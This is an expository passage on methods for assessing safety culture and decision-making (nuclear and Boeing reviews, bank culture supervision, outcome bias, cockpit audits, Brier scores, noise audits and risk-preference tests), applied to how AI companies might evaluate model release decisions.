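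INPO also reconsidered its methods. In a leaked confidential report, it warned that putting production ahead of safety could be a wider problem in the industry (Ideastream Public Media, 2002). Two years later its chief executive told the NRC that INPO needed to recognise safety culture problems better and address them more openly (Tollison, 2004). Confidentiality probably helps reviewers to be frank with a plant, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the reviews were right.

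### The Boeing panel

After the two 737 Max crashes, a 2020 US law ordered an expert panel to review Boeing. The FAA delegates some of its certification work to the manufacturer, so more than 1,000 Boeing employees approve designs or inspect parts on the government's behalf. Congress wanted to know whether the company could be trusted with this work, whether its processes fostered a safety culture, and how well it instilled "a commitment to safety above all other priorities". The panel's job did not include investigating particular accidents.

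The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* lists its sources as more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, seven surveys by the company and its unions, and over 250 interviews at Boeing and the FAA, each lasting at least an hour. The panel worked from March 2023 to February 2024 and made 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

The FAA had accepted Boeing's safety management system in 2020, and the panel agreed that the written procedures reflected international and US frameworks. But many employees did not know what the system was for or what their role in it was. The manuals kept changing, and the only explanation given for one new version of the main manual was "Major Rewrite". Boeing tracked whether its safety training worked by counting how many people had completed it, and did not measure whether they had learned anything.

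The panel found a similar gap in how employees raised concerns. Boeing had a confidential reporting portal called Speak Up, but employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. The panel could not verify that concerns raised with managers were recorded and resolved. Some managers could end up investigating reports from their own part of the company, where they also decided pay and promotions. Boeing had reorganised the staff who worked on the FAA's behalf, to protect them from pressure. The panel thought this had helped but still saw room for retaliation through salaries and layoff rankings.

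Product safety accounted for about 4% of Boeing's annual incentive award for 2022. An assessor learns more about the company's priorities from this figure than from its safety policy, in which "we make safety our top priority" became "safety is our foundation" in 2023. When the panel asked for figures showing whether Boeing's measures to protect its delegated staff were working, the company provided none.

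However, the panel was partly measuring vocabulary. Most of the employees it interviewed lacked "skillful awareness" of terms such as "just culture", even though some could describe daily activities that fitted them. A mechanic who stops the line over a loose bolt has a good safety culture even if he can't name its five components. Similarly, employees who preferred to tell a manager might have distrusted the portal, or they might have trusted the manager.

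The panel's reliability is also hard to check. The FAA report uses words like "many" and "a majority" without giving counts, and the interview team developed its criteria for evaluating the answers after the interviews. Confidentiality agreements kept Boeing's documents out of the report. Some interviewees said the company's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more careful.

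In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door blew out of a 737 Max in flight. The experts published their report the next month, so it didn't predict the blowout. They acknowledged that quality problems during their work had amplified their concerns. By April, Boeing was preparing a 90-day plan to overhaul its safety and quality practices, according to Fortune (2024).

### Psychologists in the boardroom

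Bank supervisors became interested in culture after the 2008 financial crisis. The Dutch central bank explains its approach in *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture* (2015). It hired organisational psychologists to work alongside its ordinary supervisors and study how a bank's leaders make decisions, communicate and treat one another. They read minutes, hold interviews, use questionnaires and sometimes sit in on board meetings. An observer might record who speaks, who gets interrupted and whether anyone argues against the chair. The supervisors then look for beliefs that would explain the pattern, present their findings to the board and ask for changes.

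Directors presumably behave better with a regulator in the room, so a calm, open meeting is weak evidence that a board is healthy. If nobody dares to contradict the chair even with the regulator watching, that is much stronger evidence of a problem. The central bank publishes general lessons and anonymised cases, so outsiders can't check whether the banks with the worst findings later got into more trouble.

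Australia's approach has been more public. In 2017, after the country's financial crime agency accused the Commonwealth Bank of Australia of serious failures in its money laundering controls, the banking regulator APRA appointed three people to examine the bank's governance, culture and accountability. Their *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (2018) concluded that continued financial success had "dulled the senses" of the bank, particularly to risks that did not show up in its profits. They described a complacent, overly collegial company in which senior people did not challenge one another enough. The bank's strong profits resemble Davis-Besse's run of green ratings.

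In response to these findings, APRA made the bank hold an extra A$1 billion of capital until it had fixed the problems. It also asked 36 other financial institutions to assess themselves against the inquiry. *Self-assessments of governance, accountability and culture* (2019) reported that many of their weaknesses were already well known inside the companies, some for a long time, and that the institutions did not understand their own risk culture well. APRA then made each of the other three big banks hold an extra A$500 million of capital. Extra capital requirements give a finding about culture real consequences, but banks then have a reason to hide problems from the next assessor.

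### The maturity ladder

Companies that want a simpler verdict often use a ladder. The sociologist Ron Westrum sorted organisations by how they handle information. In a *pathological* organisation people hide it or punish whoever brings bad news, in a *bureaucratic* one they pass it through the proper channels, and in a *generative* one they actively look for it. The psychologist Patrick Hudson, working with the oil company Shell, renamed the middle type "calculative" and added two more. The launch company's possible reactions to its worried engineer illustrate the five rungs:

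| Rung | What happens to the engineer's doubt |
|---|---|
| Pathological | Managers stop inviting the engineer to meetings |
| Reactive | Managers take it seriously after a model has caused harm |
| Calculative | Someone logs it, notes that 17% is below 20%, and releases the model |
| Proactive | The engineer gets ten days to investigate |
| Generative | Managers had already asked who had doubts, and had planned time for them |

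The ladder is easy to understand and can start a useful argument about where a company stands, but it is much weaker as a measure. Parker, Lawrie and Hudson (2006), in *A framework for understanding the development of organisational safety culture*, based their descriptions of the rungs on interviews with 26 oil and gas executives, so the descriptions reflect what experienced managers think progress looks like. The interviews do not show whether accidents become rarer with each step up, and Goncalves Filho and Waterson (2018), in *Maturity models and safety culture*, found that researchers had seldom tested the validity of such ladders.

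A company may also not fit on a single rung. In 2023, Boeing's manuals were calculative, but some of its staff feared the kind of retaliation that belongs on the lowest rung. Companies also may not climb one rung at a time, and the rungs may not be evenly spaced, so the average of several departments' rungs has no clear meaning.

### Why more reports can be good news

Much of Westrum's ladder is about whether people pass on bad news. Aviation tries to encourage this with confidential reporting, in which staff describe errors and near misses without risking punishment. The National Academies explain that if an airline employee breaks a procedure and reports it through a voluntary system, nobody can use the report for enforcement unless the behaviour was criminal or intentional. The psychologist James Reason called the principle behind this a *just culture*, in which people are not punished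 for honest mistakes but remain responsible for deliberate violations. The two can be hard to tell apart, and staff have to trust whoever decides which occurred.

It is tempting to use the number of reports as a score. But the number depends on two things at once:

reports = errors × share of errors that staff notice and report

Suppose one team makes 100 errors and reports 10% of them, while another makes 40 and reports 60%. The first team files 10 reports and the second files 24, so judging by the number of reports makes the safer team look more than twice as dangerous.

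In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson studied medication errors in eight hospital units. She expected better-led teams to make fewer errors, but the units whose nurses rated their managers and working relationships more highly had more detected errors. Rates ranged from about 2 to 24 per 1,000 patient-days. A second researcher, who did not know the error rates or the survey results, then observed the units and interviewed their staff. His ranking of the units by how openly people discussed mistakes closely matched their ranking by detected errors.

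Edmondson's explanation, that nurses in the better-led units were more willing to report errors, is probably right. But the sample was only eight units, and nobody knew the true number of errors, so the better-led units may also have made more of them for some other reason, such as having sicker patients. The study shows that a low error count can be bad without showing that a high one is good.

In 2003, consultants assessing Davis-Besse seem to have interpreted the numbers as Edmondson did when they listed a rise in staff reports about management as a sign that people understood the value of safety. Before the corrosion was discovered, staff had left some problems out of the plant's system because the person who reported a fault often had to fix it. At Boeing, a count of Speak Up reports would have missed most of the concerns that staff took to their managers. The FAA's own safety office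 had received about 400 reports by January 2022 from a workforce of roughly 7,000, but the total alone could not show whether staff were speaking freely or mostly keeping quiet.

To interpret a count, assessors need an independent estimate of one of the two factors. Software testers can get one by error seeding, in which they plant known faults and count how many are found. The launch company could plant 20 harmless faults in its test results over a few months. If staff report 12 of them, the reporting rate is about 60%, and 30 reports of real faults would suggest that about 50 exist. The estimate would be rough, because planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones, and it would not cover doubts like the engineer's, which are harder to plant.

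## Measuring the quality of decisions

Surveys, inspections and incident reports mostly describe the conditions in which people make decisions. To assess practitioner judgement, someone has to evaluate particular decisions. A good outcome is weak evidence of a good decision, as the launch company's three quiet months illustrate, but people find it hard to ignore the outcome when they judge the decision.

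### Outcome bias

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 20 students a list of medical decisions to rate from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor goes ahead. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when they read that the man survived and −0.05 when they read that he died, although the doctor had the same information in both cases.

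Across all the matched cases, decisions that ended well scored 0.70 higher. This may understate the effect, because each student rated both versions and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. A 2023 replication, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, did not use that design. It recruited 692 people online and found the effect again.

Telling assessors to ignore the outcome probably isn't enough. When Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should have counted, seven said no and one was unsure. Yet those seven had still favoured the decisions that ended well, and four of the eight wrongly believed that they had ignored the outcome.

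People even judge decisions by what would have happened otherwise. In a later experiment, students read about a man who chose a certain $200 over an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated his choice 15.1 when told the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when told it would have won. Similarly, people will probably think less of an AI company's decision to hold a model back for ten days if a rival releases a similar one without incident.

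Outcomes deserve some weight when the assessor doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Suppose the launch company's minutes contain only the word "approved", and criminals later use the model in an attack. An assessor could then reasonably suspect that the head of release ignored a warning. Baron and Hershey removed this kind of suspicion by telling the students everything the doctor knew. A company can do much the same by freezing the file on the day of the release, including the test results, the engineer's doubt, the options considered and the reasons for the choice. Later assessors can rate that file without learning what happened next. They will already know what happened with a famous model, so it helps to include less famous ones.

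### Watching people at work

Airlines assess judgement partly by putting observers in the cockpit. In a line operations safety audit (LOSA), an observer sits in the spare seat on ordinary scheduled flights and records the problems the crew met, the errors they made and how they handled both. According to *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)* (Klinect, Murray and colleagues, 2003), observers train for about five days and often spend three or four hours writing up one flight. Staff from different parts of the airline then check the raw data and remove observers' mistakes, such as a recorded "error" that broke no written procedure.

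The result is a profile of the airline, with no grades for individual pilots. Observers leave out names, dates and flight numbers, crews can refuse to take part, and managers and the pilots' union sign a promise that nobody will be disciplined. After more than 2,200 audited flights, Klinect and colleagues know of no pilot who was disciplined as a result. They think that without these protections, pilots would put on a performance for the observer.

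Continental Airlines ran audits in 1996 and 2000, and between them gave all its pilots a course in managing errors. By the second audit, approaches that did not meet the airline's criteria for a stable descent had fallen by 70%. However, the figure comes from a Continental training manager, and there was no comparison airline. Klinect and colleagues also belong to the organisation that helps airlines run these audits.

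European researchers developed NOTECHS (short for "non-technical skills") to rate individual pilots. *Development of the NOTECHS (non-technical skills) system for assessing pilots' CRM skills* (Flin, Martin and colleagues, 2003) divides these skills into co-operation, leadership, situation awareness and decision making. Decision making has four parts: defining the problem, generating options, assessing the risks and choosing, and reviewing the outcome. Observers have to infer these from what pilots say and do. If pilots discuss several airports they could divert to, for example, they are evidently comparing options, but a pilot who thinks well without showing it would get a poor mark.

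O'Connor, Hörmann and colleagues (2002), in *Developing a method for evaluating CRM skills*, tested the scheme on 105 flight instructors from 14 airlines. After three hours of training, the instructors watched eight short films, shot in a Boeing 757 simulator, and rated the captain and first officer in each. They agreed fairly well on the five-point scales for the four skills, with average r_wg between about 0.64 and 0.87 for each film.

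The instructors agreed either very strongly or hardly at all on whether a pilot should pass or fail. They agreed strongly about the captain who flies on to London after an engine fire, against his first officer's good advice. In another film, the captain talks his first officer into landing with an illegally strong tailwind, for commercial reasons. Forty-six per cent of the instructors failed this first officer and the rest passed him. The two panels of senior trainers who set the reference ratings, one from British Airways and one from Lufthansa, had also disagreed about him. He is in much the same position as the engineer in the launch case. Agreement on easy cases should therefore give an AI company little reassurance, because its hardest release decisions will be more like the tailwind case than the engine fire case.

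The instructors also rated decision making when the film showed none. In three instances the reference rating was "not observed", but between 78% and 86% of the instructors did not choose it. Perhaps they inferred a mark from their general impression of the pilot. An AI company would run the same risk if it asked assessors to score "judgement" after a meeting that required no decisions.

Other studies have mixed results. In a small simulator study of pilots, Gontar and Hoermann (2015) found that instructors rated social skills more reliably than cognitive ones such as decision making. But in *Psychometric evaluation of a structured assessment tool for nurse anesthetists' non-technical skills*, agreement on decision making was high, at 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect. *Should we pursue inter-rater reliability or diversity?* describes airline captains who gave the same reasons for different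 marks, which is a good argument for recording reasons as well as marks.

The UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, calls NOTECHS a "validated method" in its guidance, *GM6 ORO.FC.115 Crew resource management (CRM) training*. O'Connor and colleagues tested whether instructors agreed with one another and with experts, but not whether pilots with high marks have fewer accidents.

For an AI company, keeping a written record of waivers is more practical than sending observers to release meetings, where it could hardly promise anonymity. Delta, the first airline to try cockpit audits, could hide one crew among more than 450 flights, whereas everyone knows who the head of release is. Each time someone skips or shortens a required test, the record should give the rule, the reason, who approved the waiver, what they knew at the time and when it expires. Assessors can then rate individual waivers and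 see whether "no time before launch" was an exception in March and the usual reason by October. That would be a sign of normalisation of deviance, in which breaking a safety norm gradually comes to seem normal because nothing has gone wrong yet. The weakness is that the people being assessed write the reasons and will learn which ones sound good.

### Scoring forecasts

Forecasts are easier to mark than meetings. The usual measure is the Brier score:

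Brier score = (1/N) Σ(p − o)²

Here p is the probability someone gave an event, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and N is the number of forecasts. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If you believe the chance is 30%, saying 30% gives an expected score of 0.21, while saying 0% gives 0.30.

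Suppose two reviewers, Ruth and Tom, forecast whether each of five models will cross a capability threshold. Two of them do.

| Model | Crossed? | Ruth | Squared error | Tom | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 40% | 0.36 | 90% | 0.01 |
| 2 | Yes | 40% | 0.36 | 90% | 0.01 |
| 3 | No | 40% | 0.16 | 60% | 0.36 |
| 4 | No | 40% | 0.16 | 60% | 0.36 |
| 5 | No | 40% | 0.16 | 60% | 0.36 |
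| **Brier score** | | | **0.24** | | **0.22** |

The scores are almost the same, but the reviewers are good at different things. Ruth has perfect *calibration*, because she said 40% and 40% of the models crossed. But she has no *discrimination*, the ability to give higher probabilities to the models that cross than to those that don't. Tom discriminates perfectly but has poor calibration, because none of the models he put at 60% crossed.

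The Brier score splits into these parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + b(1 − b)

Calibration error is the average squared gap between a forecast and how often the models with that forecast crossed. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that frequency and the overall rate, b. With b at 0.4, the last term is 0.24 for both reviewers. Ruth gets 0 − 0 + 0.24, and Tom gets 0.22 − 0.24 + 0.24. Tom is probably more useful to a company choosing which models to hold back, because he can learn to lower his numbers, whereas Ruth's forecasts don't distinguish one model from another.

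But five forecasts are far too few to establish any of this. If model 2 had fallen just short of the threshold, Ruth would have scored 0.20 and Tom 0.38.

Averages can mislead too. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports Brier scores for professional forecasters on 157 questions. Their median score was 0.0225, so they were about 15 percentage points off on a typical question. Their mean was 0.157, because they were badly wrong on a minority of questions. The paper compares the median with a score of 0.1352 for OpenAI's o3 and concludes that the experts were far ahead. If o3's score is a mean, as Brier scores normally are, the experts were slightly behind. A company that worries about rare, serious mistakes should look at the mean and examine the worst forecasts individually.

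#### Forecasts before a biology trial

One AI evaluator has already collected forecasts in this way. In 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit, ran a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half of the story is in the trial itself, where some participants had AI models and the others had only the internet. The other half is in what people expected. Before the results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median answers. (Superforecasters are people with a track record of accurate forecasts.)

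| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The virologists knew the most about laboratory work but made the worst forecasts. That should worry companies that leave such judgements to subject experts, although the groups were small and all 77 people forecast the same trial. Showing who forecasts well would require a series of trials.

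METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, writes that the result surprised most of the experts and superforecasters, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also mentions the surprise. Because the forecasts were in writing, we know how large the surprise was. Baron and Hershey describe earlier experiments by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff in which people who knew an outcome overestimated how likely others would have thought it beforehand. If Active Site had asked its experts only afterwards, many would probably have remembered expecting a small effect.

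The low result doesn't mean that restricting AI models in the summer of 2025 would have been a mistake. Someone who read a median forecast of 27% had a decent reason for caution, and marking them down now because of the result would be outcome bias. Whether a forecast was right also depends on the wording of the question. A virologist who expected AI to help novices a lot was wrong about laboratory work but right about biology tasks done at a computer. On those tasks, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

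Written forecasts also show whether people change their minds. Parry and colleagues asked people to estimate the chance of a large outbreak caused by humans in 2028. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it.

But the Brier score is nearly useless for judging forecasts of such rare disasters. The middle half of the original estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. If no outbreak happens, someone who said 1% will score 0.0001, and someone who said 0.005% will score practically zero. That difference is too small to tell a good forecaster from a bad one. Companies therefore have to score forecasts on questions that come up often and resolve quickly, and hope that skill at these carries over to rare disasters.

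In the launch case, a good question would be "Will better prompting raise the model's score above 20% within ten days?" If we treat the margin of error as a 95% interval, there is roughly a 12% probability that the model's true rate is already above 20%. The engineer might put the probability of a yes at 60% and the head of release at 15%. The company should record both numbers, the date, the exact wording and what each person had seen before anyone runs the test.

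The company released the model on Friday, so nobody ran the extra test. If managers only order that test when they expect a bad result, nobody will score the forecasts behind the releases they were confident about. A company could avoid this by picking some releases at random and finishing their tests, even after launch. Someone other than the forecaster should do the testing, since an engineer who has forecast 60% has a reason to keep prompting the model until the score goes up.

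### Noise audits

Ruth and Tom have similar scores, yet they would give a company opposite advice about model 1. A *noise audit* measures this kind of inconsistency. Several people judge the same cases independently, and the auditor measures how much their judgements differ. Nobody needs to know the right answer, which makes the method attractive for AI releases, where the right answer may take years to emerge or may never emerge.

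Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016), in *Noise*, ran audits at two financial companies. Managers prepared realistic case files, and employees spent about half a day putting a dollar value on two to four of them. They all did this on the same day, without knowing that the study was about consistency. For each pair of employees, the team calculated a noise index by dividing the difference between their answers by the average of the two. If one says $600 and the other $1,000, the index is 400/800, or 50%.

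Executives at the two companies expected an index of 5% to 10%, but the averages were 48% and 60%. Employees with at least five years in the job did about as badly, at 46% and 62%. Kahneman and colleagues think that people learn to agree when they get fast, clear feedback, as drivers and chess players do. Most professionals don't get that kind of feedback, and people who approve AI models get less of it than most.

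The best-known audit took place at an insurance company, and Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein popularised it in their 2021 book, also called *Noise*. Underwriters, who set the price of insurance, priced identical policies, and the median difference between their prices was 55%, as strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* recounts. If one underwriter asked for $10,000, another would typically ask for about $17,600. The median difference between claims adjusters, who decide on payouts, was 43%. When the three asked 828 senior executives how much variation they expected in expert judgements, the median answer was 10%.

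#### Auditing release decisions

An auditor can count how often two reviewers disagree about a release, even though the decision has no dollar value. Suppose the launch company gives the cyberattack file to ten reviewers separately, and six would release the model while four would wait. Of the 45 possible pairs of reviewers, 24 (53%) disagree, so the real decision depended heavily on who happened to be in charge that week.

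Reviewers can disagree because they read the evidence differently, or because they read it alike but accept different amounts of risk. The auditor can tell which by asking each reviewer how likely it is that the model's true rate is above 20%, and whether they would release the model. If all ten reviewers say about 30% but split six to four on release, more training in statistics won't help, because the cause would be the reviewers' temperament or a company limit that is too vague to settle the case.

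Recent studies suggest that experts disagree a lot about AI risks, often most when the stakes are highest. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts rated AI answers to people with mental health problems. Their ratings varied most on some of the most dangerous answers. The average deviation was 0.598 points for answers that supported suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.461 for answers about ADHD. The paper attributes this to clinicians' differing tolerances for risk and views of how directive an AI should be. If that is right, averaging the ratings would produce a compromise that perhaps none of the clinicians would defend.

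*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which people give ratings, see how the group answered and then rate again. The experts still differed sharply on how likely catastrophic outcomes are. They disagreed more on topics with no historical record, such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities. The paper suggests that experts who disagree could work together to design a study that would settle the point.

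Experts agree more when the task is narrower. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, scored AI safety papers on eight principles, such as independent verification, marking each as absent, partly met or met. A second person scored three of the papers, and the two scorers gave the same mark in about 20 of 24 cases. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.79. That is good agreement, but it comes from only three papers, and Navaie says it doesn't validate the scheme. It is also easier to agree on whether a paper reports an independent check than on whether a model is safe to release. For questions with little evidence, Navaie recommends asking experts for probabilities and giving more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers.

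No leading AI company appears to have published a noise audit of its release decisions. A basic one would take little effort. Before each release meeting, everyone with a say would submit a vote, a probability and a sentence of reasons, and nobody would see the others' answers until all were in. Collecting the answers after discussion starts would be too late, because people adjust their views when they hear what the head of release thinks. The record would show how much reviewers disagree and how often the meeting moves towards the most senior person's view.

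If everyone at the launch company treats an unclear result as a pass, the audit will find no noise. Including a few outside reviewers would help reveal this shared habit.

### Exercises and simulators

An AI company may face only a few difficult release decisions a year, each different from the last. Exercises let assessors choose a situation and put many people through it. The simplest exercise is a written scenario with a choice of responses. A fuller one runs for several hours, like a session in a flight simulator. For the launch case, reviewers might receive the 17% result in the morning, a message from the worried engineer at noon and news of a rival's release at two. Assessors would record what each person asked for, whom they consulted, what they decided and why.

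It is unclear how well such exercises predict what people do at work. When Delta asked for the first cockpit audits in 1994, it already had results from simulator sessions and from check flights with an examiner on board. According to Klinect and colleagues, many managers thought these were good at finding gaps in pilots' proficiency but did not adequately show how crews actually worked together. This is only the managers' impression, but it is plausible, because tests show what people can do, which may differ from what they usually do. Someone reviewing an AI system in an exercise, for example, can recommend a ten-day delay knowing that no customer will leave.

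Unreliable marks also limit how well an exercise can predict people's performance at work. In Gontar and Hoermann's simulator study, test-retest reliability averaged about 0.6. The highest expected correlation between two measures is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If ratings of people's real work were also only 0.6 reliable, the exercise would be expected to correlate with them at no more than 0.6, even if it measured exactly the same judgement. The pilots' own ratings agreed with their instructors' at only about 0.5, so self-assessment is not a good substitute.

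Exercises may be better at showing what affects decisions than at ranking people. The launch company could give 20 reviewers the same file and randomly choose ten of them to hear about the rival. If eight of those ten release the model, but only four of the others do, competition is probably influencing their judgement. But a gap at least that large would occur about 17% of the time by chance, so the company would want to repeat the exercise with another case.

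To find out whether its exercises predict how well people make real decisions, a company would have to keep each person's score and later compare it with ratings of their decisions at work. The assessors giving those ratings would have to know neither the scores nor how the decisions turned out. The company would need about 85 release reviewers to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. Few AI companies are likely to have that many, so several would have to use the same exercise and pool their results.

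## Measuring temperament

Forecasts, noise audits and exercises test how people handle particular cases, while a temperament test is meant to measure a more general disposition. If the head of release shipped on Friday because they have a bold disposition, the company could in principle have found that out before hiring them. The most important disposition here is readiness to take risks, which researchers usually call *risk preference* and measure in three quite different ways.

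### Questions, gambles and habits

The simplest way to measure temperament is to ask people about it. *A Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale for adult populations* (Blais and Weber, 2006) presents a revised questionnaire in which people rate how likely they would be to do each of 30 activities, such as bungee jumping off a tall bridge or keeping a found wallet with $200 in it. The activities cover five kinds of risk: ethical, financial, recreational, social, and health and safety. One of the social risks is "Speaking your mind about an unpopular issue in a meeting at work". The engineer in the launch case did roughly that, and would count as a risk-taker. A company that hired only people with low total scores would get fewer people who take recreational risks, but it might also get fewer people who object to a release.

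Economists tend to distrust such answers because they cost nothing to give. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, used a menu of ten choices between two gambles. In the basic version, gamble A pays $2.00 or $1.60 and gamble B pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize starts at 10% and rises by ten percentage points with each choice. Five of the ten choices look like this:

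| Chance of the higher prize | Average payout of A | Average payout of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 |
| 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 |
| 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 |
| 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 |
| 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 |

Someone who cared only about the average payout would choose A four times and then switch to B. People who stay with A for longer are risk-averse. Holt and Laury found that people are risk-averse even when less than $5 is at stake, and much more so when the cash prizes are many times larger. Raising *hypothetical* prizes had no significant effect. So reviewers may seem more willing to take risks in a written exercise, where they have nothing at stake, than they would be at a real release. Even with larger prizes, the experiment would differ from an AI release, because participants gambled with their own winnings, whereas a release mostly puts other people at risk.

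The third way is to count how often people have already done risky things, such as smoking, drinking or gambling. This is closer to real conduct, but the counts depend on opportunity. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of car owners, who have more chances to drive dangerously. Similarly, a head of release will have waived more tests than an engineer who has no authority to waive any.

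### What 39 measures have in common

If these methods measured one trait, people who scored as bold on one should score as bold on the others. *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 1,507 healthy adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin. Each spent a day completing 39 measures: 22 self-reports, nine scores from gambles and games, and eight counts of risky behaviour. In one game, players earn money by pumping up a simulated balloon but lose it if the balloon bursts.

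The table shows how strongly the measures correlated on average, after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and city.

| | Self-reports | Gambles and games | Risky behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-reports** | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| **Gambles and games** | | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| **Risky behaviour** | | | 0.18 |

At a correlation of 0.06, someone in the bolder half on a questionnaire has only about a 52% chance of being in the bolder half on a game. Scores on different games were hardly related to one another either. When Frey and colleagues ranked everyone on each game and averaged the ranks, the result looked almost the same as if they had ranked people at random. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* (2025) cites 0.5 as the minimum correlation for two measures meant to capture the same thing. Measurement error can't fully explain these weak relationships,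 because the gap between games and self-reports remained after the team corrected for it.

Frey and colleagues then looked for a general factor of risk preference, which they call R, by analogy with the general factor of intelligence. They found one, mostly in the self-reports and in habits such as smoking. Their statistical model explained only 31% of the variation in people's scores, and R accounted for 61% of that, or about 19% of the total. Narrower factors, such as risk-taking in traffic, in recreation and at work, accounted for the rest of the explained variation.

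R was also stable over six months. When 109 of the participants repeated the measures, their two R scores correlated at 0.85, so someone in the more cautious half the first time had roughly an 82% chance of being in it again. The average correlation was 0.68 for single self-reports and 0.46 for the games. The narrower factors were considerably less stable, which is a problem for anyone who wants to measure risk-taking at work in particular.

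Bagaïni and colleagues, drawing on 358 measures and 579,114 people, are more sceptical and question whether the measures capture the same thing at all. The average correlation across all pairs of measures was 0.17. They estimate an average reliability of about 0.6 for self-reported attitudes and habits, and only 0.25 for gambles and games.

It therefore makes little sense to call someone "cautious" without saying how we know and what they are cautious about. We can defend saying that someone describes herself as careful with money and did so six months ago too. Predicting that she will hold back a doubtful model because she is a cautious person relies on weak inferences from what she says to what she does and from money to AI releases.

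### In defence of asking people

Frey and colleagues argue that the questionnaires reveal more about temperament than the games do. They cite a meta-analysis of impulsivity in which people's self-descriptions correlated at about 0.5 with descriptions by people who knew them, compared with about 0.1 for laboratory tasks. Self-reported impulsivity and self-control also predict drug use and financial security better than the tasks do.

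This is probably because a game captures a few minutes of behaviour in an odd situation, while someone answering a question can draw on years of their own decisions. In *How people know their risk preference*, Arslan, Brümmer and colleagues (2020) asked people to explain their answers. People tended to recall important risks they had chosen to take. Strangers who read these explanations formed similar views of how willing the writers were to take risks.

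This is a good defence of self-reports against games, but it doesn't show that self-reports predict conduct well. Counts of smoking and drinking are usually self-reports too, so people who like to think of themselves as daring may exaggerate both their appetite for risk and how often they smoke or drink. *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency* (2026) separated liking risk from taking risks, and found that the first predicted the second poorly. Bagaïni and colleagues also note that few studies have tested predictive validity. An AI company choosing between a questionnaire and a balloon game should choose the questionnaire, as long as the people answering have no reason to lie.

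### Hazardous attitudes in the cockpit

People in aviation have tried for decades to connect temperament with accidents. The FAA's *Aeronautical Decision-Making*, a chapter of its handbook for pilots, describes five "hazardous attitudes" and gives an antidote to each for pilots to memorise. The right-hand column adapts the attitudes to the launch company.

| Attitude | Antidote | What someone might say before a launch |
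|---|---|---|
| Anti-authority | Follow the rules. They are usually right. | "The 20% limit is just paperwork." |
| Impulsivity | Not so fast. Think first. | "Let's ship today and see." |
| Invulnerability | It could happen to me. | "Nobody misuses our models." |
| Macho | Taking chances is foolish. | "We can fix anything after launch." |
| Resignation | I'm not helpless. I can make a difference. | "A rival will release one anyway." |

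According to the FAA, student pilots who took its course in decision-making made about 10% to 50% fewer errors of judgement in tests, and one large operator's accident rate fell by 54% after it adopted the materials. But the course also covers stress and risk assessment, so we can't tell how much the teaching on attitudes contributed. Even if changing attitudes helps, that wouldn't show that a test of attitudes can identify dangerous pilots.

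David Hunter, a psychologist at the FAA, spent years trying to build such a test. In *Risk Perception and Risk Tolerance in Aircraft Pilots*, Hunter (2002) distinguished failing to see a risk from seeing it but accepting it, either of which can lead to a bad decision. About 400 visitors to an FAA-sponsored website rated how risky various flights were, then played three games meant to show how much risk they would accept. Only 4% had been in an accident in the previous two years, too few to analyse properly, so Hunter counted hazardous events instead, such as running dangerously low on fuel or getting lost.

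Pilots who saw less risk in flying in bad weather had been in more of these events, though the link was weak. Scores on the games were almost unrelated to the number of events. Hunter concluded that skill at recognising risk matters more than personality.

The games may be partly to blame, however. In one of them, a pilot picks from ten aircraft, one of which is defective. Each safe flight earns points, and picking the defective aircraft loses all the points for that round. If every flight is worth the same, stopping after k flights yields k × (10 − k)/10 on average, which is highest at five flights. In the two rounds that Hunter used for scoring, the pilots stopped after 4.8 on average. Their choices may reflect good arithmetic as much as a taste for risk. The result for bad weather also has another possible explanation, since the events came before the ratings. Surviving flights through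 storms may have led pilots to see less danger in them.

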